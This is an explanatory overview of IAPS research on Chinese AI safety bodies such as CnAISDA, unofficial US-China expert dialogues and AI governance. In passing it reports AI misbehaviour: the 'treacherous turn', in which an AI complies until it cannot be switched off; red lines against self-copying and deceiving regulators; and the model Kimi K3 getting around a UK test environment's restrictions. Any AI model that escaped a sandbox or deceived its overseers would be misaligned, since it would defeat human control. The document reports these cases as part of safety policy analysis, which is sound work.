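# IAPS research on China's AI safety institutions and US–China AI governance

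## What IAPS is and why it studies China

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a think tank that studies the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Since 2023, a small team there has written about which Chinese institutions work on AI safety, how Chinese and Western experts can discuss it, and what kind of contact the US and Chinese governments could sustain. Most of these publications contain practical advice for officials or for people who organize meetings between experts.

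### Origins, funding and people

IAPS began as the AI Governance and Strategy department of Rethink Priorities, a California-based think tank with links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Rethink Priorities turned the department into the new institute in 2023, according to the tax filing in Impala's *Rethink Priorities*. It still handles IAPS's operations, and IAPS still answers to Rethink Priorities' board. IAPS released its first publications in late September 2023, as Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*. IAPS's *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* describes three teams at launch: one on AI regulation in the United States, one on "compute governance" (policy on the chips and data centers that AI needs), and one called "International governance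 & China".

IAPS accepts no money from for-profit organizations and relies on philanthropies and individual donors. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, has been a major supporter. It recommended grants of $2,916,898 in January 2024 and $828,049 in April 2024. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for AI Policy & Strategy General Support* describes the January grant as money for salaries and other operating costs. Matsakis placed IAPS among several new Washington groups that shared this funding source and a concern with AI catastrophe. The ban on corporate funding guards against commercial pressure, but it does not make the institute independent of its funders' starting assumption that advanced AI could do harm on a very large scale.

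Oliver Guest wrote or co-wrote much of the China work. In June 2023, when the group was still a department of Rethink Priorities, Guest was the only person on its China workstream. Karson Elmgren, who came later, has a degree in Chinese and experience at RAND, OpenAI and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In *Introducing Logogram*, Elmgren argued that machine translation is excellent but not reliable enough when the exact wording of a policy document matters. Sarah Godek and Clarissa Koh have also contributed to the China work.

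Several of the papers had co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, RAND and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Governance Gap*, the RAND collaboration, compared how the US and China govern general-purpose AI. IAPS lists three areas where the paper found differences: the focus of domestic regulation, its key principles, and the approach to international governance. Guest has since joined the UK AI Security Institute, and Elmgren now runs the international strategy team, as Elmgren and Koh announced in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*.

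The institute's current mission statement, *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI*, also puts more weight on national security and protecting innovation than the launch statement did. Other IAPS researchers work on restricting China's access to advanced chips. In its review of the year, IAPS (2025) listed a report on chip smuggling into China and research on location verification that informed the Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress. Wanting to limit a rival's computing power is consistent with wanting to avoid accidents with it, but a Chinese official deciding how to treat an IAPS proposal for cooperation would have reason to consider both lines of work.

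### Why the United States and China

*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) gives the reasons for focusing on the United States and China. Both are among the leaders in building powerful, and so potentially dangerous, AI systems. Their relations are also very strained, so they are less likely to cooperate or share safety information by default. A successful dialogue between them is therefore worth more than one between countries that would have talked anyway. For example, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and the European Union had signed several bilateral agreements on AI safety with one another by late 2024.

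This argument has a gap, because the hostility that makes cooperation rare also makes attempts at it more likely to fail. The case therefore depends on outside effort being able to make success more likely. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, is more reserved about what agreements can do. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, he judged that, at least for now, the measures that matter most are the ones each country takes at home, perhaps with some light coordination. If he is right, the IAPS agenda matters less but still has a purpose, since even light coordination requires each side to know whom to contact.

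*Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, an IAPS report by Delaney, Kostylew, Guest and colleagues, sets out three severe risks: takeover by misaligned AI systems, war arising from competition over AI, and the use of AI by a small group to concentrate power. It compares nine "strategic visions", or high-level accounts of how the world might get past these dangers. The visions differ on the role of government, the centralization of AI development and the relations between great powers. Better cybersecurity at AI companies looks desirable in almost all of them, but a larger American lead over China looks less valuable in those that try to preserve a balance of power.

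The other publication concerns deterrence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had proposed that states will sabotage any rival that makes a bid for sole control of superintelligence, and that this threat could keep the peace much as mutual nuclear destruction does. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Delaney (2025), in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, broke the argument into three premises and put a probability on each:

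- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent).
- Given that expectation, China carries out attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months (about 60 percent).
- Given both, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

Each figure assumes that the earlier premises hold, so multiplying the figures (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) gives roughly 25 percent. They are one analyst's judgments, and modest changes to them would change the result considerably. Wildeford and Delaney had already argued in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI deterrence is unlike nuclear deterrence. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replied that no state could trust a rival that alone had superintelligence.

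For the China team, the more useful parts of the memo are about perception and verification. The first premise depends on what Chinese leaders believe, and Delaney noted that influential people in China seem more skeptical than their American counterparts that large language models will lead to superintelligence. Delaney also recommended researching how to verify an agreement to pause or limit AI development, whether or not one favors deterrence.

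### What an AI safety institute is

When Guest and Elmgren looked for Chinese institutions to talk to, they compared them with the AI safety institutes described in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024). An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed body that studies, tests and helps set standards for the safety of advanced AI. The first began in Britain as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government set up in April 2023, renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned into the AI Safety Institute in November. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues called these three the "first wave".

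The three bodies are part of government, have technical expertise, and have a specific mandate for the safety of advanced AI, leaving other AI policy to other agencies. None has regulatory powers. Araujo and colleagues saw advantages in this, because an institute with few powers can stay small, hire specialists and avoid some political fights. Being part of government still probably made companies more willing to give access to their models, since a refusal might invite stricter rules. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the British government also argued for a state body on the grounds that tests bearing on national security require very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold.

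Safety evaluations are the center of the work. An evaluation runs an AI system through a set of tasks to find out what it can do and how it behaves. The British institute tested whether models could assist cyberattacks, supply expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, act autonomously in ways that people might struggle to control, or give harmful answers when users tried to get around their safeguards. The three bodies were far from equal in resources or output, as the position in October 2024 shows:

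| Institute | Parent body | Funding | Work on evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | £100 million until 2030 | Published test results and an open-source testing framework, Inspect |
| United States | National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department | $10 million for 2024/2025 | Detailed plans, plus testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI |
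| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | Unclear | Study of evaluation methods, with no research and development of its own |

Araujo and colleagues sorted the institutes' work into three core functions. *Research* covers evaluations and other technical work to make advanced systems safer, along with grants and partnerships that build up the field. *Standards* work turns the results into guidelines and test protocols for industry and other governments. Developing a standard is separate from officially setting one, which the British institute left to the AI Standards Hub at the Alan Turing Institute. *Cooperation* means connecting governments, companies and scientists, for instance through the AI summits, the International Network of national institutes and the scientific report on AI risks that Yoshua Bengio chaired. *Chinese AISI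 Counterparts* (2024) used the same three functions as its criteria.

Araujo and colleagues discussed three limits of the institute model. The first is its narrow focus. Some critics say that developers can game the tests and that testing an AI model in isolation reveals little about its effects in use, while others say that attention to safety hurts competitiveness. The institutes may also duplicate the work of existing organizations, such as the international standards bodies. Finally, they depend on voluntary access from the companies they examine, which could soften their judgment or weaken support for regulation. The discussion of duplication matters more for China, because the report noted there that only high-income jurisdictions had founded such institutes and that China, though it attended the AI summits, wanted international cooperation to run mainly through the United Nations.

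Both leading institutes have since changed their names and direction. Britain's became the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025, days after the Paris AI summit, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025). SC Magazine UK reported that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, tied the new name to cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse, and said the institute would work with defense scientists, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Home Office. The institute now has more than 100 technical staff. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ.

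In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to assess adversaries' AI systems as well as American ones. Elmgren and Koh describe CAISI as the US government's main point of contact with frontier developers, with agreements to test models before release, so the technical work has continued under the new name. The security remit probably makes both bodies more awkward partners for a Chinese laboratory than they were in 2024, when IAPS made its comparison.

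### Official and unofficial contact

In track I dialogue, officials speak for their governments. In track II dialogue, private citizens or experts speak in a personal capacity, even if some have close professional contacts in government. This distinction is less clear with China. Guest and colleagues expected participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government ties, on average, than Americans would, which may limit what they can say and affect how others interpret it. They saw a precedent in the Pugwash Conferences, the Cold War meetings of scientists, where Soviet participants were closer to their government than Americans were to theirs.

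Track I contact on AI between the two countries was thin up to the end of 2024:

- **November 2023.** The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain. The signatories recognized particular risks at the "frontier" of AI, from deliberate misuse and from unintended problems of control, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Two weeks later Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in California, agreed to hold government talks on AI.
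- **May 2024.** Officials from the two countries met in Geneva for the first round of those talks. The American side raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side objected to American restrictions on its technology sector. They issued no joint statement, and no second round took place that year.
- **November 2024.** Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement included no means of verification.

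A year of contact thus produced a shared description of the risks and one narrow principle, but no standing body to develop either further. The IAPS publications address three practical tasks that follow from this. The first is to find the right institutions in China and judge how much influence they have. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) takes up this task in a study of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The second is to hold unofficial dialogues without leaking sensitive information, on which IAPS published reports in 2023 and 2024. The third is to build official channels between the governments, which is the aim of the US–China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue that IAPS proposed in September 2026.

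## Finding Chinese counterparts and judging their commitment

When IAPS began its search, China had no AI safety institute, although there were rumors that it would create one. In *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, published in October 2024, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest looked for Chinese institutions that the US and UK institutes could talk to in the meantime. They defined a counterpart as a Chinese institution that has government links and does work similar to that of the US and UK institutes. They expected their profiles of these institutions to be useful even if China did announce an institute, since it might grow out of one of them. They did not endorse every form of contact with the institutions they named.

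### How the search worked

Elmgren and Guest used only public sources. They began with English-language work on Chinese AI policy, including reports by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Matt Sheehan's series on Chinese AI rules. They then searched in Mandarin on Google and Sogou, a Chinese search engine. They tried two possible translations of "AI safety institute", and combined "AI safety" with words for testing, standards and international cooperation. Finally, they searched Chinese government websites for similar terms.

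To qualify, an institution had to perform at least one of the three core functions of an AI safety institute: research, standards or cooperation. If this was only a small part of its work, Elmgren and Guest wanted more than one sign of activity, such as several publications. The institution also had to be part of the Chinese government or closely linked to it, because such bodies are more likely to influence policy and more natural partners for a foreign government agency. This rule excluded most university groups and companies.

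The Mandarin word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so work on "AI safety" may concern censorship or cyber defense. Sheehan has pointed out that the Communist Party has usually used "controllable" AI to mean national control over the technology. Elmgren and Guest therefore described what each body tests. For example, FlagEval, an evaluation platform run by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), has a "safety and values" category. It covers helping with cyberattacks and other crimes, but also slandering the Communist Party and harming China's national image. In 2024 it had no test of whether a model could escape human control.

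### The five recommended bodies

Elmgren and Guest recommended five institutions, each for particular topics:

| Institution | What it is | Recommended for | Example of its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Think tank within the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Evaluations | Fangsheng, a platform for testing AI models |
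| Shanghai AI Lab | Government-backed research institution | Research, evaluations and cooperation | SALAD-Bench, a test that covers help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons |
| TC260 | Committee of the national standards body | Standards | A voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework |
| Institute for AI International Governance | Policy research institute at Tsinghua University | Cooperation | A yearly international forum, which in 2023 had a session on frontier AI safety |
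| BAAI | Government-backed institute that develops large AI models | Cooperation | A yearly conference with a forum on AI safety |

The recommendations reflect a judgment about what each body does best. BAAI works on all three functions, but Elmgren and Guest thought its main contribution to safety was bringing Chinese and foreign experts together.

The Fangsheng tests give an idea of Chinese evaluations in early 2024. CAICT put 7,343 questions to eight language models, including Alibaba's Qwen1.5 and Meta's Llama 2. The questions fell into 12 categories, among them religious bias, dangerous chemicals and "anti-human tendencies". Each model received a "responsibility score", the share of questions it answered accurately and appropriately, and a "safety score", which also counted refusals. A model that refused every question would therefore score 100 percent for safety and zero for responsibility.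 CAICT did not reveal which model earned which score, and this limits what outsiders can learn from the tests.

### Where the choice took judgment

Peng Cheng Lab, a government-funded laboratory in Shenzhen, met the criteria, but Elmgren and Guest did not recommend it. Its director, Gao Wen, is one of China's more prominent voices on extreme AI risks. Gao presented on AI to the Politburo, the party's top leadership, in 2018 and co-wrote one of the most detailed Mandarin papers on how AI might escape human control in 2021. The paper discusses the "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves as people want only until they can no longer switch it off.

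The laboratory is also one of China's main "cyber ranges", where people practice attacking and defending computer networks, and it formally collaborates with the military's National University of Defense Technology. This experience might help it evaluate cyber risks from AI, but a foreign institute that shared its testing methods with the laboratory could end up helping Chinese cyber offense.

Military and security links were a matter of degree, however. Elmgren and Guest recommended Shanghai AI Lab even though they noted that it shared some staff with SenseTime, a company under US sanctions for its role in surveillance in Xinjiang. In March 2025, five months after the report came out, the US government put BAAI, one of the five recommended partners, on its Entity List, which bars American organizations from transferring technology to those listed. Organizations are usually listed for ties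 to foreign military activity. The listing made BAAI much harder for Americans to work with, and in an October 2025 AI Frontiers article, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Scott Singer, Elmgren and Guest expected it to discourage even contact that remained legal.

TC260's work also raised the question of how to interpret changes in official documents. In February 2024 it published guidance on testing generative AI for problems such as bias, privacy violations and forbidden political content. It also encouraged companies to pay attention to "long-term risks", including deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons, but set no tests for them. TC260 then began to turn the guidance into a national standard, which has more authority. The first draft, in May 2024, left out the passage on long-term risks.

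This probably means that the committee was not yet willing to write extreme risks into a formal standard, rather than that it had lost interest. It was still willing to discuss them in voluntary documents. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024, covers both loss of control and easier access to weapons of mass destruction. Elmgren and Guest kept TC260 on their list and advised approaching the individuals who had worked directly on AI safety.

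The list of recommended partners does not include the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which is both the country's main online censor and its leading AI regulator. Technical cooperation with the CAC could contribute directly to human rights abuses. Yet if China ever blocked a model as too dangerous, the CAC would probably make that decision. The institutions on the list are therefore suitable partners, but not necessarily the most powerful institutions.

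### China's official counterpart

China launched an official counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Singer and colleagues studied it through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents.

They traced CnAISDA's origins to a small group of Chinese scientists who had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s. Several prominent Chinese experts signed international statements on these risks in 2023, and the new institutes in Britain and the United States then gave them a model. At BAAI's conference in June 2024, Chinese panelists welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute. A month later the party leadership called for a system of AI safety supervision, without specifying which risks it should cover. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai began competing to become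 China's institute. In September Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave a speech at the United Nations with a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of CnAISDA's current Chinese name.

CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions, and its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University. Its leading figures have good connections both abroad and in the Chinese government:

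- **Andrew Yao** is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science. At a Shanghai conference in 2024, Yao said that humans would be "eliminated" by AI if they did nothing about the danger.
- **Xue Lan** heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and advises the State Council, China's cabinet.
- **Fu Ying**, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has been the main public advocate of CnAISDA, although its website did not list her when Singer and colleagues wrote.
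- **Zeng Yi** also directs a municipal AI safety institute in Beijing and has briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks.

CnAISDA's main purpose was to represent China in international discussions. It was a coalition with no staff or budget of its own. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not test AI models, though some of its members evaluate models independently. According to Singer and colleagues, the coalition structure let the government avoid choosing a winner among competing institutions, and the lack of a testing role avoided putting a new burden on Chinese developers.

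Even the name suggests different messages for different audiences. "Safety" comes before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

### How the 2024 list compares

Four of Elmgren and Guest's five earlier choices are represented among CnAISDA's founders. A Tsinghua news item, the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), lists eight founding institutions, including CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab, BAAI and Tsinghua, which houses the governance institute that Elmgren and Guest had recommended. Their fifth choice, TC260, is not represented.

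The other four founders are Peking University, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). None had its own profile in the 2024 report. IAPS wrote in a note on its web summary, *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, that the report described most of CnAISDA's members, which is true only if one counts brief mentions, such as those of Zeng's employer. The rule against purely academic groups may explain why Peking University was missing. CCID would have been hard to predict by any method because it had little connection with AI safety. Singer and colleagues called it the most surprising member and suggested it might be there to provide administrative support or speak for industrial development.

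The report was less successful in judging the Chinese AI Safety Network, which Zeng had announced in June 2024. Elmgren and Guest doubted the network's importance, partly because its website existed only in English. CnAISDA's website was also only in English when it launched. An English-only site may be a sign that a body has little role inside China, but the government could still choose that body to speak for the country abroad.

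The method worked well for finding the institutions that would represent China. It is less useful for identifying who sets the rules, because the CAC and TC260 are both outside CnAISDA.

### The dispute over motive

How much CnAISDA matters depends partly on why the Chinese state supports it. One view is that China's leaders have begun to share the experts' fears. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, only its second on the subject. The official summary referred to "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. People who take this view also point to the National Emergency Response Plan of 2025, which included AI among the risks the state should prepare for.

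Such statements are hard to interpret because a call for "control" of AI may refer to control by the party. The AI Safety Governance Framework is more specific. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the 2024 version did not rule out that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, also saw growing concern about the abuse of open-source models. According to China Daily, Shanghai AI Lab researcher Wang Yingchun wrote on the CAC's website that the framework was meant to protect humanity's long-term survival. The framework clearly addresses more than censorship, although it is voluntary.

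Critics see China's AI governance as a bid for political control at home and influence abroad. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that China treats AI safety above all as a matter of regime security. Models offered to the public must reflect "core socialist values". Under TC260's testing guidance, developers should check 4,000 items from each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5 percent contain "illegal and negative" information. Wong and Fedasiuk fear that China will spread such rules through international standards bodies, regional agreements and exports of digital infrastructure. American companies would then have to censor their models or leave the market, while Chinese companies would already comply. A Carnegie Endowment (2026) paper similarly describes Chinese AI diplomacy as an effort to reshape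 global rules to suit Beijing's authoritarian interests.

The evidence for domestic political control is strong because the rules make that control explicit. The claim that China exports those rules is less certain. Wong and Fedasiuk report that China filed 505 proposals with two international standards bodies in 2025, but they acknowledge a debate over whether such numbers reflect real influence. They want the United States to participate more actively in multilateral forums and compete there.

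The two views are also compatible, because the experts and the government may have different reasons for supporting the same organization. Singer and colleagues concluded that the experts seem genuinely worried about catastrophe, but that the government probably backs the organization mostly because it wants to take part in global governance. The government's immediate priority was economic growth.

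The behavior of Chinese companies up to late 2025 fits this more cautious assessment. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments similar to those international developers had made at the Seoul summit. DeepSeek did not sign the slightly expanded version that CnAISDA presented in July 2025. AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, although compliance elsewhere was also patchy. The most encouraging sign was a framework for managing frontier risks, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published together with test results for Chinese and foreign models. They used the British institute's Inspect software for the work.

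Differences in regulation make such comparisons harder. Current policy illustrates each of the differences that *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Governance Gap*, the RAND comparison, identified:

- **The focus of domestic regulation.** China requires companies to test generative AI and submit it to the CAC before offering it to the public. American developers submit to government tests voluntarily.
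- **The key principles of that regulation.** Chinese rules include political values that American regulators could not adopt.
- **The approach to international governance.** China prefers to work through the United Nations, while the Trump administration is wary of multilateral bodies.

An "AI safety evaluation" may therefore mean a legally required check of political content in China and a voluntary test for dangerous capabilities in the United States. Experts from the two countries would need to clarify which they mean before comparing results.

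### The record in 2026

Events in 2026 mostly support the view that the Chinese state puts growth, political control and international influence first. But they also show that concern about losing control of AI has spread from academic advisers to regulators.

Singer and colleagues had proposed using the World AI Conference in Shanghai to judge how seriously China's leaders took frontier safety and whether concrete commitments would follow. Xi Jinping gave the keynote at the July 2026 conference and said that AI should "always remain under human control". Of the 15 points in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), four are mainly about security. They call for leading companies to develop AI prudently and equip their models with guardrails, and for clear limits on what AI agents may decide. Most of the others concern the use of AI in industry,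 open-source development, energy and help for developing countries. The statement sets no thresholds for dangerous capabilities and requires no tests.

The most concrete outcome was an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body in Shanghai that aims to help developing countries benefit from AI. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* had predicted that such an organization would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. That had not happened by July, when CnAISDA still described itself as representing China in exchanges with foreign institutes.

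CnAISDA held a closed-door meeting at the conference for more than 70 participants from China and abroad, including members of delegations from Britain and the United States. Yao spoke about misuse, loss of control and "cognitive erosion", and presented Tsinghua's progress on automating tests of frontier models. A Shanghai AI Lab researcher presented a scheme for rating how mature an organization's safety work is. CnAISDA's role had changed little since 2025. It promised to continue research on evaluations and standards, but the technical work presented at the meeting came from its members.

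Regulators did more in May, when the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which can carry out complex tasks with little supervision. According to The Straits Times, developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behavior by agents. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk and say that users should have the final decision. The guidelines are the best evidence in 2026 that official concern has practical consequences.

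Two other measures are more modest. The authorities began building a national safety benchmark. It addresses problems such as data leaks and hallucinations, according to Richard Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026). In September the government released a third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, with more attention to agents and robots. The framework is still not mandatory, although regulators may use it as a guide, according to a Chinese legal scholar in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

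Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, argues in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) that China's main debate is between control and speed, whereas the American one is between safety and speed. Lee places the CAC and the Ministry of State Security on the side of control, and the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, on the side of speed. The latter two are carrying out a plan to raise the use of AI agents and similar products above 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The experts who worry most about frontier risks appear to have much less authority than either group.

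In a September essay, for example, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six kinds of AI risk, beginning with hostile forces using fake videos and automated accounts to cause unrest. Chen's remedies included stronger party leadership and more domestic technology, but not slower development.

CnAISDA's known links are mostly with the parts of the Chinese government that favor fast AI development. CAICT and CCID both belong to the industry ministry, and an official of the planning commission has publicly confirmed that the government backs CnAISDA. These links make CnAISDA useful to foreign institutes that want to reach Chinese experts, but it is doubtful that it can connect them with the regulators who can stop a model.

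China also rejected a September proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow frontier AI development worldwide, and its foreign ministry called the proposal "fearmongering". In The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), the analyst Lian Jye Su said that Beijing sees AI as a "core sovereignty capability". But the rejection is weak evidence of whether China takes the risks seriously, since President Trump also opposed a slowdown and the two governments still agreed that month to hold talks on AI risks.

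There is less evidence about Chinese developers. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but does not publish the results. SCSP notes that companies worry more about breaking political content rules, which could threaten their business immediately, than about distant catastrophes. But the technical problem is already appearing in tests. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute. If a Chinese company delayed or changed a release because of such a result, that would be better evidence of commitment than another pledge.

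## Holding unofficial dialogues without leaking sensitive information

Once organizers know whom to invite, they have to decide how to run the meeting and what to discuss. *International AI safety dialogues*, which IAPS published in October 2023, mainly covers how to run the meeting. A May 2024 brief covers how to find topics that experts from rival countries can discuss without revealing sensitive information.

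### The evidence behind the 2023 advice

Guest and colleagues had a particular kind of track II, or unofficial, dialogue in mind. Most participants would be technical experts, and they would discuss catastrophes caused by "misaligned" AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Few people had written about such meetings, so the advice draws on three other sources:

- **Similar past events.** From 1957, the Pugwash Conferences brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear arms control. The Asilomar Conference of 1975 produced safety guidelines for research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. A series of workshops on AI ethics has connected Eastern and Western researchers since 2019.
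- **Handbooks on track II diplomacy.** The main ones are by Burgess and Burgess (2010) and Jones (2015), all experienced practitioners.
- **The authors' own experience.** They specialized in AI governance as it relates to China and international relations.

All three sources have limits. Pugwash's most influential meetings took place decades ago, with few Chinese scientists. Asilomar hardly crossed political divides, since only 12 of its 139 participants came from countries that were not US allies, including five from the Soviet Union. The handbooks are mostly about ending violent conflicts, often between groups within one country. The authors also had little experience of AI safety dialogues, and they told organizers to ignore a recommendation if the reasons for it did not apply. The advice therefore rests on analogy, without any comparison of AI dialogues that did and did not follow it.

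### Running the meeting

Guest and colleagues wanted funding for the dialogues to come from sources that neither country would see as partisan. Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because much of its funding came from Cyrus Eaton, whom critics considered biased toward communism. But neutrality is hard to achieve, since other critics thought Pugwash was too anti-communist. Guest and colleagues also suggested a neutral location that is easy to reach, such as Singapore or Switzerland, noting that visa problems had kept some scientists away from Pugwash.

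They recommended the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. They were less sure about keeping the list of participants secret. Secrecy protects people from political attack. President Lyndon Johnson's administration, for example, avoided Pugwash for fear that opponents would accuse it of dealing with communist stooges. But secrecy also makes a meeting look less legitimate. Paul Berg, the main organizer of Asilomar, thought that inviting journalists had made its recommendations more acceptable to the public.

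One compromise is to name only some participants and publish a summary. A public statement can show that experts in both countries share a concern, so that neither side delays safety measures because it believes the other will not reciprocate.

Participants should be well connected, willing to look beyond official positions, and varied in their views about the other country. They also need to know how little influence their counterparts may have. Otherwise, if a Chinese company later ignores what one of its researchers said at a meeting, the Americans may feel that the researcher misled them.

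Guest and colleagues generally favored inviting people from other countries, which makes the event look less like a contest between two powers. But the ten countries that produced the most AI research were the United States, China, India and seven clear US allies. Adding leading experts from other countries could therefore tilt the meeting against China.

The tone should be one of joint investigation rather than negotiation. Technical questions help because they often have answers that people can work toward together. At Asilomar, for example, scientists discussed how to create modified organisms that could not survive outside the laboratory, and Berg thought this kept them engaged. A facilitator can also point out misunderstandings. Jones once broke a deadlock between two groups this way. Each group saw its own politics as messy and the other's as orderly, so each expected the other to act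 first. For Chinese and English speakers, a shared glossary would help with ambiguous words such as *anquan*.

### Three ways to do harm

People can leave a dialogue persuaded that AI will be powerful but not that it is dangerous. Guest and colleagues had repeatedly seen people respond to warnings about AI by wanting their own group to develop it faster. They advised facilitators to focus on accidents, which threaten everyone, and to spend little time on military uses.

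Unofficial dialogues can also discredit the people who attend. Outsiders may see them as disloyal, or officials may think they are conducting foreign policy without permission, as happened to some people involved in Pugwash. Participants should make clear that they speak only for themselves, and organizers should invite some who are hawkish toward the other country.

Finally, participants may share technical knowledge about building more capable AI. This could speed up development, help reckless actors and make institutions unwilling to send staff. Guest and colleagues thought the added risk was small, because researchers who want to share an insight can already publish it, and those who don't will probably be careful around rivals. They still recommended rules against sharing technical specifics, and suggested leaving out researchers who work directly on the most advanced systems unless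 their presence was especially valuable. The drawback is that those researchers may know the most about the latest dangers.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together senior scientists from China and the West, closely resemble the meetings that the 2023 report describes. Fynn Heide, who co-wrote the report, helped develop the first dialogue and then co-founded the Safe AI Forum, which runs the series, according to the research organization FAR.AI's page *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025.

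The first meeting called for coordinated global action. The Beijing meeting went further and proposed "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, including copying themselves autonomously and deceiving regulators (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*).

IDAIS publishes the names of its statements' signatories, who include Fu Ying and Zeng Yi. Both became leading figures in CnAISDA. The dialogues have therefore reached people with access to the Chinese government, although this does not prove that the dialogues changed policy. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares IDAIS with Pugwash, which it describes as influential in several arms control treaties. IDAIS has produced joint statements by scientists, but nothing comparable to a treaty.

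### Two tests for a topic

Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, looked more closely at the danger of leaks. They distinguished proliferation, which spreads knowledge of how to build stronger offensive or dual-use AI, from unintended capabilities disclosure, which reveals how strong a country's AI already is when its government wants to keep that secret. Their analysis amounts to two tests:

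1. **Proliferation.** Can people discuss the topic properly without non-public technical details of AI systems?
2. **Unintended disclosure.** Can they discuss it without non-public facts about what a country's or company's systems can do?

If the answer to both is yes, the topic is low-risk. Guest and Williams found such topics within seven themes. On safety evaluations, they favored discussing how to govern the tests and were more cautious about sharing technical methods. The other six themes also pass only in part:

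| Theme | Lower-risk topics | What raises the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Governance by AI developers | Lessons from risk assessments and outside audits | Details of how a company examines its own models |
| National governance | Whether to have one AI regulator or several | Using unreleased systems to argue that a risk is urgent |
| International governance | New institutions and red lines | Citing experiments on unreleased systems |
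| Non-proliferation | When to hold back research, and how to limit the spread of dangerous AI to third countries | Details that would help someone get around the protections |
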